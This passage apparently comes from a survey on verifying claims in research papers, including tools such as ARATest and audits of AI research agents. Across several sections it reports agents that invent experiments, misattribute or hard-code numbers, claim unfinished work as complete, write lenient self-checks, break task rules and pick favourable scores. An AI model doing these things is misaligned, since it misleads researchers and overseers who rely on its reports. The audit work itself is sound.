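He and colleagues planted one error in each of 24 tables and tested the checker with wider tolerances. With a tolerance of 0.005, it found all 24 errors. At 0.02 it found only six, all of them swaps of two values. The checker raised no false alarms on the unaltered tables at any tolerance, so widening the tolerance brought no benefit here.

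### A wrong ratio in a published paper

Zhao, Hajishirzi and Cao (2024), in *APT*, present a way to remove unneeded parameters from a language model while training it for a task. They state that on a model called RoBERTa their method trains 8.4 times faster than a rival that removes parameters only after a first round of training. Their table gives both training times as percentages of the time for ordinary training, 5,128.3 for the rival and 592.1 for APT:

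5,128.3 / 592.1 ≈ 8.66

Rounding cannot explain the gap. The smallest ratio the printed values allow is 5,128.25 / 592.15, or 8.660, and the largest is 5,128.35 / 592.05, or 8.662. A stated ratio of 8.4 could have been rounded from anything between 8.35 and 8.45. These ranges do not overlap, so the claim contradicts the table. The same kind of claim also fails for a second model, T5, where the paper gives 8.2 but the table gives 4,523.5 / 484.7, or about 9.33.

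The stated figures match a coarser table in the paper's first version, so the authors probably updated the table and forgot the text. Another table, of raw training times, gives 8.66 for RoBERTa but 8.13 for T5, so the two tables also disagree about T5. ARATest cannot compare tables with each other, and He and colleagues found this second discrepancy only when they had AI agents trace the error by hand. These discrepancies don't affect the paper's main point, since APT is at least eight times faster in every version of the numbers. The error is easy to miss because 8.4 appears nowhere in the table, and a reader would have to do the division to notice.

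Each violated verdict comes with a witness, the set of observations that decided it. For a claim about every case, these are the failing cases. ARATest saves them with the declaration, the text of the claim, the version of the relation, and the printed precision and source line of each value. He and colleagues moved the APT files out of the working directory and recomputed the verdict from this record alone. The witness is enough to reproduce the violation because one valid failing case disproves a claim about every case, whatever the other cases show. A verdict that such a claim holds could still be overturned by one new failing case. Replaying a witness repeats only the calculation, so a declaration that selected the wrong cells would produce the same wrong verdict each time.

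### Reversals outside the scope

The image-recognition claim about four named datasets, which illustrated scope earlier, comes from Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*. They wanted to predict how accurate a model will be on unfamiliar images from its results on a standard collection, ImageNet. The usual predictor is the model's accuracy on ImageNet. Theirs is LCA distance, which measures how serious its mistakes are by their distance in a hierarchy of word meanings. Taking a cat for a dog is a smaller mistake than taking it for a car. For 75 models, the strengths of correlation with accuracy on each new dataset were:

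| Dataset | LCA distance | ImageNet accuracy | In the claim's scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.903 | 0.275 | Yes |
| ImageNet-R | 0.883 | 0.140 | Yes |
| ImageNet-A | 0.839 | 0.094 | Yes |
| ObjectNet | 0.956 | 0.522 | Yes |
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.582 | 0.980 | No |

ARATest first checks the four cases in scope, and all four pass. It then checks the excluded dataset, finds the reversal and labels it a documented boundary, so the claim holds. Shi and colleagues explain that they exclude ImageNet-v2 because it looks so much like ImageNet that accuracy on one carries over to the other. They list this among the limitations of their measure.

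If the claim had covered shifted datasets in general, the same row would have counted against it, and ARATest would have labelled it an over-claim. The paper's abstract comes close to that wording, since it mentions five shifted datasets and then reports a strong correlation without making an exception for ImageNet-v2. A declaration based on the abstract could therefore have led to a different verdict, even with the same table.

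### How many claims the method reaches

He et al. tried ARATest on all 243 claims in 33 compiled artifacts, most of them made from machine learning papers. The artifacts contained no declarations, so one AI agent wrote them afterwards and an AI reviewer compared each with its claim. A declaration counted as faithful only if it covered every substantive number and condition in the claim.

| Outcome | Claims | Share of 243 |
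|---|---|---|
| Faithful declaration, fully bound to evidence | 54 | 22.2% |
| of which held | 32 | 13.2% |
| of which violated | 8 | 3.3% |
| of which inconclusive | 14 | 5.8% |
| Not fully bound | 189 | 77.8% |

The checker decided 40 claims, or 16.5%. For five of them, it only compared the claim with a summary already in the artifact, and excluding these lowers the share to 14.4%. Both figures probably overstate how well the tool works, because He and colleagues designed the catalog while studying the same 243 claims. They present the results as a limit on what the current catalog can reach, not as an estimate for new papers.

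In a trial with a smaller catalog of relations, the agent wrote 24 declarations, and the reviewer checking them for faithfulness accepted 18. The reviewer withdrew five of the other six because they changed the claim, for example by testing only whether one value was larger than another when the claim gave a specific ratio. Such a test is easier to pass, so a "holds" verdict from it would be misleading. About half of the claims the agent skipped in that trial needed a relation the smaller catalog lacked, often because they stated the size of a difference and not just its direction. In the final count, 26 of the 54 claims use relations for checking stated numbers.

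Four of the eight violations came from the original publications. Two were the numerical errors that the papers' authors later confirmed, the APT error and one in a paper by Knappe and colleagues on weighting a language model's alternative answers to a question. That paper reports gains of 3.14 and 0.97 points for one of its methods on two sets of maths problems, but its table gives averages of 2.44 and 0.91. The stated gains match the averages for the paper's other method (for the second set, only after correcting one printed gain), so they appear to have been attributed to the wrong method. The remaining two were smaller mismatches, one in a table caption and one in released data.

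The other four violations came from the compiled artifacts. One came from the swapped column headings described earlier, and two arose because the compiler had turned cautious claims into strict ones. The fourth involved a claim from the artifact's own analysis, which the paper had never stated. A violated verdict in this sample was therefore as likely to come from a faulty record as from a faulty publication, and only checking the source could show which.

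Seven of the 14 inconclusive claims could not be settled because the printed values were rounded too coarsely. For example, one paper reports a gain of 21.8 points, which matches the difference between the 79.1 and 57.3 in its table. But each table value could be off by 0.05, so the difference could be off by 0.1, while a stated gain of 21.8 allows an error of only 0.05 either way. Settling such a claim requires unrounded results or a new run. Of the other seven claims, four hold after correcting a misreading in the artifact or the declaration, one holds on the authors' raw data, and two involve small overstatements in their papers.

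He and colleagues also recorded why 189 claims remained unbound:

| Reason | Claims |
|---|---|
| The claim needs another method, such as a mathematical proof | 123 |
| The meaning of the claim is unresolved | 49 |
| The evidence is missing or unusable | 16 |
| The claim needs a test that nobody had yet run | 1 |

A larger catalog would help with some of these claims, such as those about correlations or growth rates. It would do little for the 49 claims whose wording does not specify what to test, which is the general problem of binding.

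### Seeded errors and language-model judges

For a comparison with language models, He and colleagues planted 553 errors in tables from two papers, one on teaching image classifiers new categories and one on steering the output of language models. Some errors swapped the values of a method and its competitor. Others moved a value past the point where a comparison reverses, some by one unit in the last printed decimal place and most by more. Each method received the declared property and the relevant values, so none had to interpret the original sentence. The two language-model judges both used gpt-6-luna, one unaided and one with access to a calculator.

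A method got credit for finding a planted error only if it declared a violation and cited a comparison that the error affected, with the correct values. Some altered tables led to identical inputs, so the tests used 504 distinct sets of evidence. A method could give the correct verdict on a set without finding the planted error.

| | ARATest checker | Unaided judge | Judge with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
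| Planted errors located | 553 of 553 | 342 of 553 | 319 of 553 |
| Correct verdicts | 504 of 504 | 458 of 504 | 385 of 504 |
| Same verdict in all five runs | Fixed by design | 396 of 504 | 259 of 504 |
| Average seconds per attempt | 1.66 | 15.11 | 16.81 |

The test's design guaranteed the checker a perfect score unless its code contained a bug. He and colleagues kept an altered table only if exact arithmetic confirmed that the edit had reversed a comparison in the declared property, and the checker applies that same property. The score does not measure how often a model writes the correct declaration.

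The judges' scores need a different correction. The unaided judge missed 211 errors, but in 127 of those cases it correctly refuted the property by citing another failing comparison. The judge with the calculator did the same for 75 of the 234 errors it missed. In one case, the unaided judge cited 10.9 against 11.0, while the planted error was in 29.8 against 30.8. One of the two papers made this especially likely, because its unaltered table already violated the declared property. The instructions also asked the judges only for enough evidence to justify a violation, so a judge could follow them and still miss the planted error. If any valid refutation counts, the unaided judge succeeded on 469 of the 553 errors and the judge with the calculator on 394.

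Which score matters depends on the use. An editor deciding whether to send a paper back needs only a correct verdict, but an author who fixes only the comparison a judge cited may leave another error in place. The verdict scores are also a weak measure because 485 of the 504 sets violated the property, so a program that always answered "violated" would have scored 485 and beaten both judges. It would have failed on all 19 valid controls, where neither the judges nor the checker raised a false alarm.

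Some of the judges' mistakes were plain misreadings. The unaided judge accepted a claim that one value was at least as good as another when the values were 84.75 and 84.77, a shortfall well above the rounding limit. The calculator made little difference because the judge that had it used it in only 44 of 504 first attempts, and 37 of those attempts then exceeded the limit on input length. That judge scored lower mostly because of such failures, so its score is weak evidence of whether a calculator helps.

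The judges' verdicts also varied between runs. When He et al. ran each judge five times on the same evidence, the unaided judge gave the same verdict every time on 79% of the sets, and the judge with the calculator did so on 51%. An author who reran a judge after correcting a table could not be sure whether a new verdict came from the correction or from chance. In a much smaller test with three faults planted in a program, all three methods found every fault.

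Both tables of planted errors came from the same two papers, and no human checked the altered versions. AI reviewers judged the declarations in the coverage study. The only people who reviewed any of the findings were the authors who confirmed the two errors in their papers.

### Running the same test on new results

A table is only enough to check claims about what its authors measured. The contract doesn't specify where the values come from, so ARATest can also have an agent run a paper's released code and apply the same test to the new results. Because the agent might change something it shouldn't, a failing result counts as feedback for a person to investigate, not as a refutation of the claim.

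He and colleagues ran six such tests on code from two papers. Four held and two were inconclusive. One test concerned MMD-FUSE, a statistical method for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. It checked whether the method's detection rate, averaged across random seeds (the starting values for a program's random numbers), stayed between 0.13 and 0.23. One of the three seeds gave 0.235, but the average was 0.2075, so the claim held. Testing each seed separately would have wrongly reported a violation, because the claim was only about the average. As a control, the agent shuffled the labels of the two samples to remove any difference between them, and the rate fell to 0.075, as expected.

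Another test found that the MMD-FUSE paper gives one value for a setting called the temperature, while its released code uses another. Switching to the paper's value lowered the detection rate by 4.15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.01 to 5.28. The verdict was inconclusive because the interval extends past 5 points, the largest change allowed by the rule fixed in advance. The discrepancy exists regardless of that verdict, and comparing the paper's sentences with its tables would not have revealed it.

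Agents did worse when they ran the tests without a review of each design. Seven of the 60 scheduled runs produced complete reports. These yielded 11 checks, of which six held and five were inconclusive. In three of the four MMD-FUSE batches that held, the agent had reused a seed or a row order already recorded in the artifact, so those results added almost no new evidence.

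## Tracing each number to the experiment that produced it

If an agent copies a score from the wrong run into both the text and the table of its paper, the two will agree, so finding the error requires the result files. Searching them for the number is not enough, because an agent's directory can hold thousands of results and the same number often occurs in several places.

Suppose the agent in the electricity example moves on to a third town, Westby, and trains three models: a baseline, one that uses temperature and one that uses public holidays. Its files contain these entries:

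| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| westby / baseline / test_error | 38.42 |
| westby / temperature / test_error | 35.71 |
| westby / holidays / test_error | 34.18 |
| Log line: "loading took 36.93 seconds" | 36.93 |

The correct sentence in the paper is "With temperature, the test error in Westby was 35.7." If the agent writes 34.2 instead, it has reported the holidays run under the wrong name, but a search for the number still finds a match. A search would also find a match for 36.9, even if the agent made it up, because that number appears as the loading time.

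Experiment-tracking software can confirm that someone could repeat a run with its recorded settings, but according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), it does not confirm that the recorded score was computed on the data the paper names. A number may also come from an outdated run. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) describes a project whose final audit looked for numbers left over from before a bug fix. A script also compared 77 quantitative claims with the result files and reproduced all of them. Such a script must be given the expected source of each number in advance. If a paper has no list of sources, a checker has to infer each one from the words around the number.

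### The Into the Unknown benchmark

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 open research problems each. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The agents had no time limit, and their instructions required every number in their papers to trace to a log entry.

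A language-model judge, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, then inspected the files of all 135 submissions. It graded each one four times on three gates (integrity, completeness and the scientist's standard), and the majority verdict counted. A submission passed the integrity gate only if it met every integrity criterion. Of the 21 that passed it, 11 were by GPT-6-Astra itself, six by GPT-5.6-Sol and four by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. No submission passed all three gates. Of the 114 that failed on integrity, 90 had a mismatch between paper and code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed.

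The agents could restart up to five times to review their own work, but their reviews were often too lenient. In one run, Claude Fable 5 built its completeness check from the list of experiments it had launched, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete even though the agent had never scheduled four of its planned experiments. Lee and colleagues found lenient checking of some kind in 58 of the 64 runs they inspected.

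The judge's verdicts also matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments of whether a paper had met its research goal. But the scientists were not asked to trace numbers to files, so this agreement is weak evidence that the integrity verdicts are right.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed all 540 judgments, four for each submission, to find out which integrity criteria failed. These are some of the failure rates after combining the four verdicts:

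| Criterion | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| The code matches the paper | 52% |
| Numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The work follows the method stated in advance | 27% |
| Claims about what the agent ran are accurate | 26% |
| The program computes its results and does not hard-code them | 1% |

In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. Overt cheating was rare, but the false claims that work had been completed were probably not all clerical slips. The hand-labelling that followed covered only numbers.

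### Misattributed or invented

A failed criterion doesn't show whether the agent invented a number or took it from the wrong place. To tell these cases apart, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. The annotators saw each number in context, alongside the three recorded entries that best matched it, and could open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
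| Traceable | A recorded result gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) had the wrong source. The share is 81% after weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers. One paper reported the baseline's fidelity, 0.9992, as that of its proposed method. Another presented a standard deviation as an error. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, which appeared in the files only as a time in seconds.

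A presence test, which accepts any number that occurs somewhere in the result files, catches few such errors. It accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in another. It also accepted 88% of the values that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had deliberately made wrong by changing the final digits.

That last figure also weakens the case that most unsupported numbers are misattributed. If nearly nine in ten wrong values match something in the files by accident, an invented number would usually have a match too, and an annotator could label it "wrong source". The kind of match is better evidence of misattribution. Most of the 47 matched a value from a related run, model or statistic, as one would expect if the agent had picked up the wrong result, and only a few matched an unrelated line such as a timer.

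The split may differ for other agents. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent to audit 6,978 claims in 144 AI-written papers, partly by rerunning code. For 1,174 claims, the experiment described in the paper did not match the code, and in 44.6% of those cases a simulated or hard-coded value replaced part of the experiment. Some of the papers came from systems released in 2024 and 2025, so current agents may do this less. Chen and colleagues also use "fabrication" for any reported result that conflicts with a saved log, including many that Alfaqeeh and colleagues would call misattributed.

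Two annotators, both from the research team, separately labelled 48 of the numbers by hand and agreed on 93.8%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.75 before the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 75% stayed the same and every change was towards "wrong source", so the count of traceable numbers may be slightly too high.

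### How the checker finds a source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that tests whether the words around a number fit the entry the number matches. The checker uses fixed rules and no language model.

1. **Extract the numbers.** The checker reads the paper's LaTeX source and collects every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It stores the context of each, which is the surrounding 160 characters in prose, or the row label, column header and caption in a table.

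2. **Index the results.** It collects every number in the result files and logs, along with its labels. It ignores the paper, the code and the agent's notes, since a number there is no evidence that an experiment produced it. It also sets aside bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 numbers.

3. **Find candidate matches.** For a number v printed to d decimal places, a recorded value u is a candidate if it rounds to v:

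   |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

   For percentages, it also tries 100u, so 8.04% can match a recorded 0.0804.

4. **Score the context.** Let C be the set of content words around the number in the paper and E the set of words that label the recorded entry. The score is

   s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The score rises with the number of shared words and falls when the labels contain many unshared words. The checker keeps the highest score among the candidates, S.

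5. **Compare with decoys.** The checker repeats the scoring for ten nearby wrong values, v + k × 10⁻ᵈ, where k is ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 or ±10. It then calculates

   p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / 11

   If one or more decoys do as well as the real number, the match could be a coincidence.

6. **Give a verdict.** The number is certified if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. Since 1/11 is about 0.09 and 2/11 is about 0.18, the number has to beat all ten decoys. A number that has candidates but fails either test is "unattributed". A number with no candidates is "untraced".

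In the Westby sentence, the content words are "temperature", "test", "error" and "Westby". Ignoring file names, the three possible numbers have these results:

| Number in the sentence | Matching entry | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.7 | Temperature run, 35.71 | 4 / (√4 × √4) = 1.00 | Certified |
| 36.9 | Loading time, 36.93 | 0 | Unattributed |
| 34.2 | Holidays run, 34.18 | 3 / (√5 × √4) = 0.67 | Certified, wrongly |

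The checker rejects the coincidental match but accepts the number from the wrong run. It compares the sentence only with entries that have the stated value, so it never compares it with the temperature run, which fits the wording better. The decoys would expose this error only if the two results were close. For instance, if the holidays error were 35.3, one decoy would be 35.7, which would match the temperature run and score higher.

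Scores for real papers are much lower because 160 characters contain many words that appear in no label. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was an entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a value of 0.87487. It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best of these was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker correctly, but narrowly, declined to certify the number.

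### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the two thresholds before they labelled any numbers. They then tested the checker on a development sample and on submissions they had held back until its rules were final. Leaving out the settings and extraction errors, the results were:

| Sample | Certified | Traceable among certified | Not certified | Traceable among not certified |
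|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 56 | 51 | 95 | 61 |
| Held out | 29 | 27 | 31 | 19 |
| Total | 85 | 78 | 126 | 80 |

Certificates were correct 92% of the time, with a 95% interval from 84% to 97%. The sample deliberately included extra certified numbers, so the table makes certificates look more common than they are. With weighting to correct for this, the checker certified about 23% of all numbers and about a third of the traceable ones.

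Most of the uncertified numbers were also traceable, 72% in the development sample and 57% in the held-out sample after weighting. A reader who treated every uncertified number in the table as false would have rejected 80 sound numbers to catch 46 unsupported ones. A person needs to check each uncertified number, and a missing certificate alone does not justify accusing anyone of misconduct.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 sound numbers that the checker missed, to see why. In 13 cases, it had found the right entry, but the score fell just below the threshold, often because the sentence reported several results at once. In six, the files held many similar results with similar labels, and a decoy matched equally well. In the other 18, a different entry scored best, usually a log line or an entry with a vague label. Clearer labels would help, and a recorded link from each number to its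 entry would make the search unnecessary. Yin and colleagues propose that agents save the exact table row and value behind each claim, but they have not built a checker that uses these links.

The checker's two tests, the context score and the decoy test, guard against different errors. With the context score alone, the checker certified 103 numbers, of which 95 were traceable. It was as precise as the full version and found 17 more traceable numbers, but it also certified 18.9% of deliberately wrong values, compared with 1.3% for the full version. The decoy test is therefore worth using mainly when a reader suspects that an agent has invented numbers.

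Because the checker ignores whole numbers, it cannot detect errors like the 400 rounds of training or the ten seeds.

### A language model with the same evidence

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written guide, each number's context and the three best-matching entries, and asked it to label the number. They compared the methods on 129 numbers not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable.

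| Method | Accepted | Traceable among accepted | Share of traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence test | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Checker and language model both accept | 52 | 51 | 54% |

On these numbers, the language model was as precise as the checker (89%) and found far more of the supported ones. Across the full sample, however, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven. All 19 were values from the wrong source. The model needed the checker to find the candidate entries, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would do alone.

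The two methods work best together. When both accepted a number, they were almost always right. Among the numbers that only the language model accepted, 80% were traceable, so its verdict can help a person decide which uncertified numbers to check first.

### Differences between agents

The checker finished on 102 of the 135 submissions and found 14,577 numbers to check in 99 of them. It failed mostly on submissions with very large files, so the results may not hold for the biggest projects. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers (from only four submissions) and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents.

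Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the two OpenAI agents report more traceable numbers, and that easier-to-read files do not explain the gap. Their evidence is that the checker certified about half of the traceable numbers in the labelled sample, both for GPT-5.6-Sol and for the other agents combined. But they chose the sample so that about 40% of its numbers were certified, which makes those two shares more similar. If the checker certifies 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's numbers and those certifications are nearly always correct, it must find well over half of that agent's traceable numbers, compared with about a third overall. Clearer labels in GPT-5.6-Sol's files could therefore explain part of the gap.

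The results for Claude Opus 5.5 are also hard to interpret. The judge rated its integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's, yet the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the judge checked only the headline results, since it applied just two or three criteria on number tracing to each paper. When they examined 14 of the uncertified numbers, they found some that were traceable and others that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved.

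### A second judge

The benchmark's judge was the same model as its highest-scoring agent, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same instructions and rubric. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed six. The two agreed on the verdict for 22 submissions. The average share of integrity criteria that failed was:

| Developer of the agent | Submissions | Original judge | Second judge |
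|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, so the OpenAI agents' lead doesn't appear to depend on having an OpenAI judge. The second judge was more lenient with every group, especially agents from its own developer, Anthropic. That could be favouritism, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the model may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

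Some of the disagreement between the judges could be chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think this unlikely because the second judge's grades were almost perfectly consistent, but they had it grade only four submissions more than once. In a larger test by Lee and colleagues, each judge graded the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6-Astra gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 69.2%. Since one failed criterion is enough to fail a submission, a single changed answer can reverse the verdict. No human expert settled the disagreements, so it is unclear whether the true number of passes in the 30 submissions is closer to six or to 12.

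## Checking described methods and results against code and reruns

A number that matches the agent's result files can still be misleading, because the program might not produce it again or might not do what the paper describes. Rerunning the submitted program tests for the first fault, and comparing the method section with the code tests for the second.

In the electricity example, rerunning forecast.py would confirm the test error of 45 megawatts for Northby with temperature, but would not reveal that the program trains one model while the paper describes an average of five. Finding that mismatch requires reading the code, which could not confirm the test error.

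| | Rerunning the program | Comparing the method with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Reported score, program, data, scoring rules | Method section, program |
| Who decides | Software compares two numbers | A person or language model reads both |
| Allowed difference | A numerical margin | Missing detail, but not a different algorithm |
| Common problems | Missing files, random variation, different hardware | Code that never runs, several versions of the program, judges who disagree |

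### The Chain-of-Evidence audit

Meng and colleagues applied both operations in their audit of 75 papers. Five agent systems worked on five optimisation problems from computer systems research, such as assigning language models to processors or sending data cheaply between cloud regions. Each system wrote three papers per problem, and all of them used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every problem has an official scoring program, so the auditors could score any submitted solution themselves. They made four checks:

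1. Score verification. A language model extracts the main score from the paper. Software then scores the submitted program again, five times, and compares the results.
2. Specification violation. Five language-model judges look for code that breaks the task's rules, for instance by storing the answers to known test cases. A paper fails if at least three judges flag it.
3. Reference verification. Software looks up each bibliography entry in scholarly databases, and a language model examines the near matches. This establishes that a cited work exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it.
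4. Method-code alignment. Language-model judges read the method section beside the program, and the majority decides. A simplified description passes, and only a fundamentally different algorithm counts as a mismatch.

Score verification has to allow for random variation between runs. If s is the paper's score, s̄ the mean of the five reruns and σ their standard deviation, the score passes when

|s − s̄| / |s̄| ≤ max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|)

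Suppose five reruns of forecast.py give a mean error of 45 megawatts. If the standard deviation is 0.1, three standard deviations are only 0.67% of the mean, so the 1% minimum margin applies. Scores from 44.55 to 45.45 pass, and the paper's incorrect 44 fails. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the margin widens to 4% and the 44 passes, so errors are harder to detect in programs whose results vary more between runs.

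The audit produced these results:

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers breaking task rules | Invented references | Methods matching the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
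| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Only 12 papers per system have a reproducible score, because one problem's score depends partly on how fast the program runs, which varies with the hardware.

Good results on one check are little evidence of good results on the others. DeepScientist's scores nearly always reproduced, but a fifth of its references did not exist. Its instructions required the agent to look up references in databases, but the logs of all 15 writing runs show that it never did.

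### Why scores failed to reproduce

Meng and colleagues examined every score failure by hand and confirmed 22 errors, including some in the papers that the table leaves out:

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| The paper and program use the same measure but give different values | 13 |
| The score comes from a different stage of the agent's search | 4 |
| The paper has no readable main score | 2 |
| The paper and program use different measures | 2 |
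| The program cannot be rerun | 1 |

Nine of the 13 differing values were within 5% of the reported score, a gap that random variation could explain. But all nine papers reported a better score than the rerun gave, and chance alone would produce differences in both directions. An agent that runs its program several times and reports the best result would produce this pattern.

The four scores from the wrong stage all came from AI Scientist-v2, the successor to the Sakana agent described earlier. It searches for solutions in four stages. In the last stage, ablation, it removes or changes one component to measure its effect. In one run the submitted solution scored 22.79, but the paper attributed to it a score of 25.39, which came from an ablation experiment. The agent that wrote the paper had received summaries of all four stages and picked the more favourable number.

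Some failures are weaker evidence against the paper. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed because they import helper files that existed only in the original experiment folder. AutoResearchClaw plans projects with several files before taking into account that the benchmark accepts only one. These submissions were incomplete, but their reported scores could still have been real. Random variation of 2 to 3% also contributed to AutoResearchClaw's failures on one problem, even though the tolerance is meant to absorb it. Five reruns give only a rough estimate of σ, so a few correctly reported scores probably failed.

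A paper's score can also come close to passing verification when the code doesn't implement the method the paper describes. One AutoResearchClaw paper on scheduling database transactions reported a score of 3,311, and the reruns averaged 3,214, just outside the tolerance. The paper attributes its score to a system called STAR, which detects conflicts with a compact encoding, estimates costs with a fast approximation and spaces out the most contested transactions. The code does none of this; it runs the full simulator at every step and groups transactions differently. AutoResearchClaw's writing agent has no access to the solution's logic, so it has to guess the method from the experiment's metadata.

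The judges listed 95 discrepancies between method and code in 25 papers from four of the systems. In 49 of these discrepancies, the code omitted a component the paper described, left it incomplete or replaced it with something trivial. In another 37, the code used a different kind of algorithm, such as a fixed rule where the paper claimed a search guided by a language model. The remaining nine, all in AutoResearchClaw papers, were hidden switches or code apparently written to inflate the score.

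### Limits of the audit

Score verification is mechanical once a language model has extracted the score. Language models judge method-code alignment by majority vote, and people checked only a sample of the verdicts.

The rule-breaking check shows how such a vote can fail. One task is to rearrange a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation. Three systems raised their scores by moving values between columns, which scrambled the table. The scoring program did not detect this because it checked only the numbers of rows and characters. Three or more judges flagged AI-Researcher's paper, but only two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's. By the auditors' own account, the reported zeros for DeepScientist and ScientistOne should each be at least one. People reviewed every paper that failed the first three checks, but nobody systematically searched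 the papers that passed for missed failures, so the true failure rates are probably higher.

Adapting the systems to the benchmark put AI Scientist-v2 at a disadvantage. Its original instructions assume that the task is to train a model, so Meng and colleagues had to rewrite them throughout. The rewritten instructions still included the goal of testing many parameter settings, which encouraged the agent to break the rules by calling the scoring program directly. Meng and colleagues therefore advise against comparing AI Scientist-v2 with the other systems on rule-breaking or method-code alignment.

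Meng and colleagues consider AI Scientist-v2's score results valid, but these are also doubtful. The system normally uses a language model to choose its final program. Meng and colleagues instead took the highest-scoring program, which used a different algorithm in all 15 runs, and did not regenerate the papers. Some papers may therefore describe and report scores for a program that the auditors did not rerun. Two more of the seven score failures occurred because a setting differed between the search and the rerun, which switched off the program's tuning step.

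The auditors also built the system with the best results, ScientistOne. It checks its draft claims against the record and discards solutions it flags for breaking the rules, so it screens for some of the same faults as the audit. Its lead is good evidence that this screening works on those faults, but weaker evidence that its papers are more reliable in general, especially because all five problems have an official scoring program and most research does not.

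### Experiments that never took place

Score verification tests one number per paper, usually the most prominent, but experiments in less conspicuous parts are easier to invent. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, describe an agent that starts from a published paper and its code, and edits the code until the results improve. They compared three of its papers with the underlying code and results. At least two of the papers described secondary experiments that the agent had never run, although its instructions forbade this.

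The other paper described a step that exists in the code only as an optional component, which the experiments did not use. A search of the code would still find that step, so comparing the method with the code requires checking which parts of the program actually run.

Requests for improvement made the problem worse. When an AI reviewer asked for more thorough ablations, the writing agent often invented them, and the review score rose. Telling the agent not to invent data did not solve this. Giving it detailed, clearly organised summaries of the experiments actually run helped more, though some inventions remained. The AI reviewers could not detect these inventions because they saw only the paper. Some of the papers that Miyai and colleagues did not select had higher review scores but contained more false numbers and claims.

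These findings date from 2025, and the agent used Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since surpassed. But agents still reported unfinished work as complete in the 2026 *Into the Unknown* benchmark.

### ReAgent

An audit that covers secondary experiments has to start from all of a paper's claims, not just its main score. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with ReAgent, which checks claims against the code and then runs the code.

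In the static stage, ReAgent reads the code without running it:

1. A language model turns each claim into a structured record of the method, data, settings, measure and reported result. Shen and colleagues call this record a claim contract, but unlike ARATest's contract it contains no rule for computing a verdict.
2. ReAgent surveys the code, starting with the instructions and configuration files and moving on to the relevant functions.
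3. It links each claim to the code that should implement it and looks for missing or different methods, hard-coded results, and test data that the program used in training.
4. For claims that need a run, it specifies what to execute and what evidence to collect.

In the dynamic stage, one agent plans the runs and another carries them out. The second agent may repair a file path or install missing software, but it must not change the method. ReAgent then labels each result as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced.

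The "blocked" label separates missing evidence from contradictory evidence. One report claimed an image quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent obtained only 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the final scoring step, on images already in the folder. It labelled the result "blocked" because a complete run might have produced 32.24.

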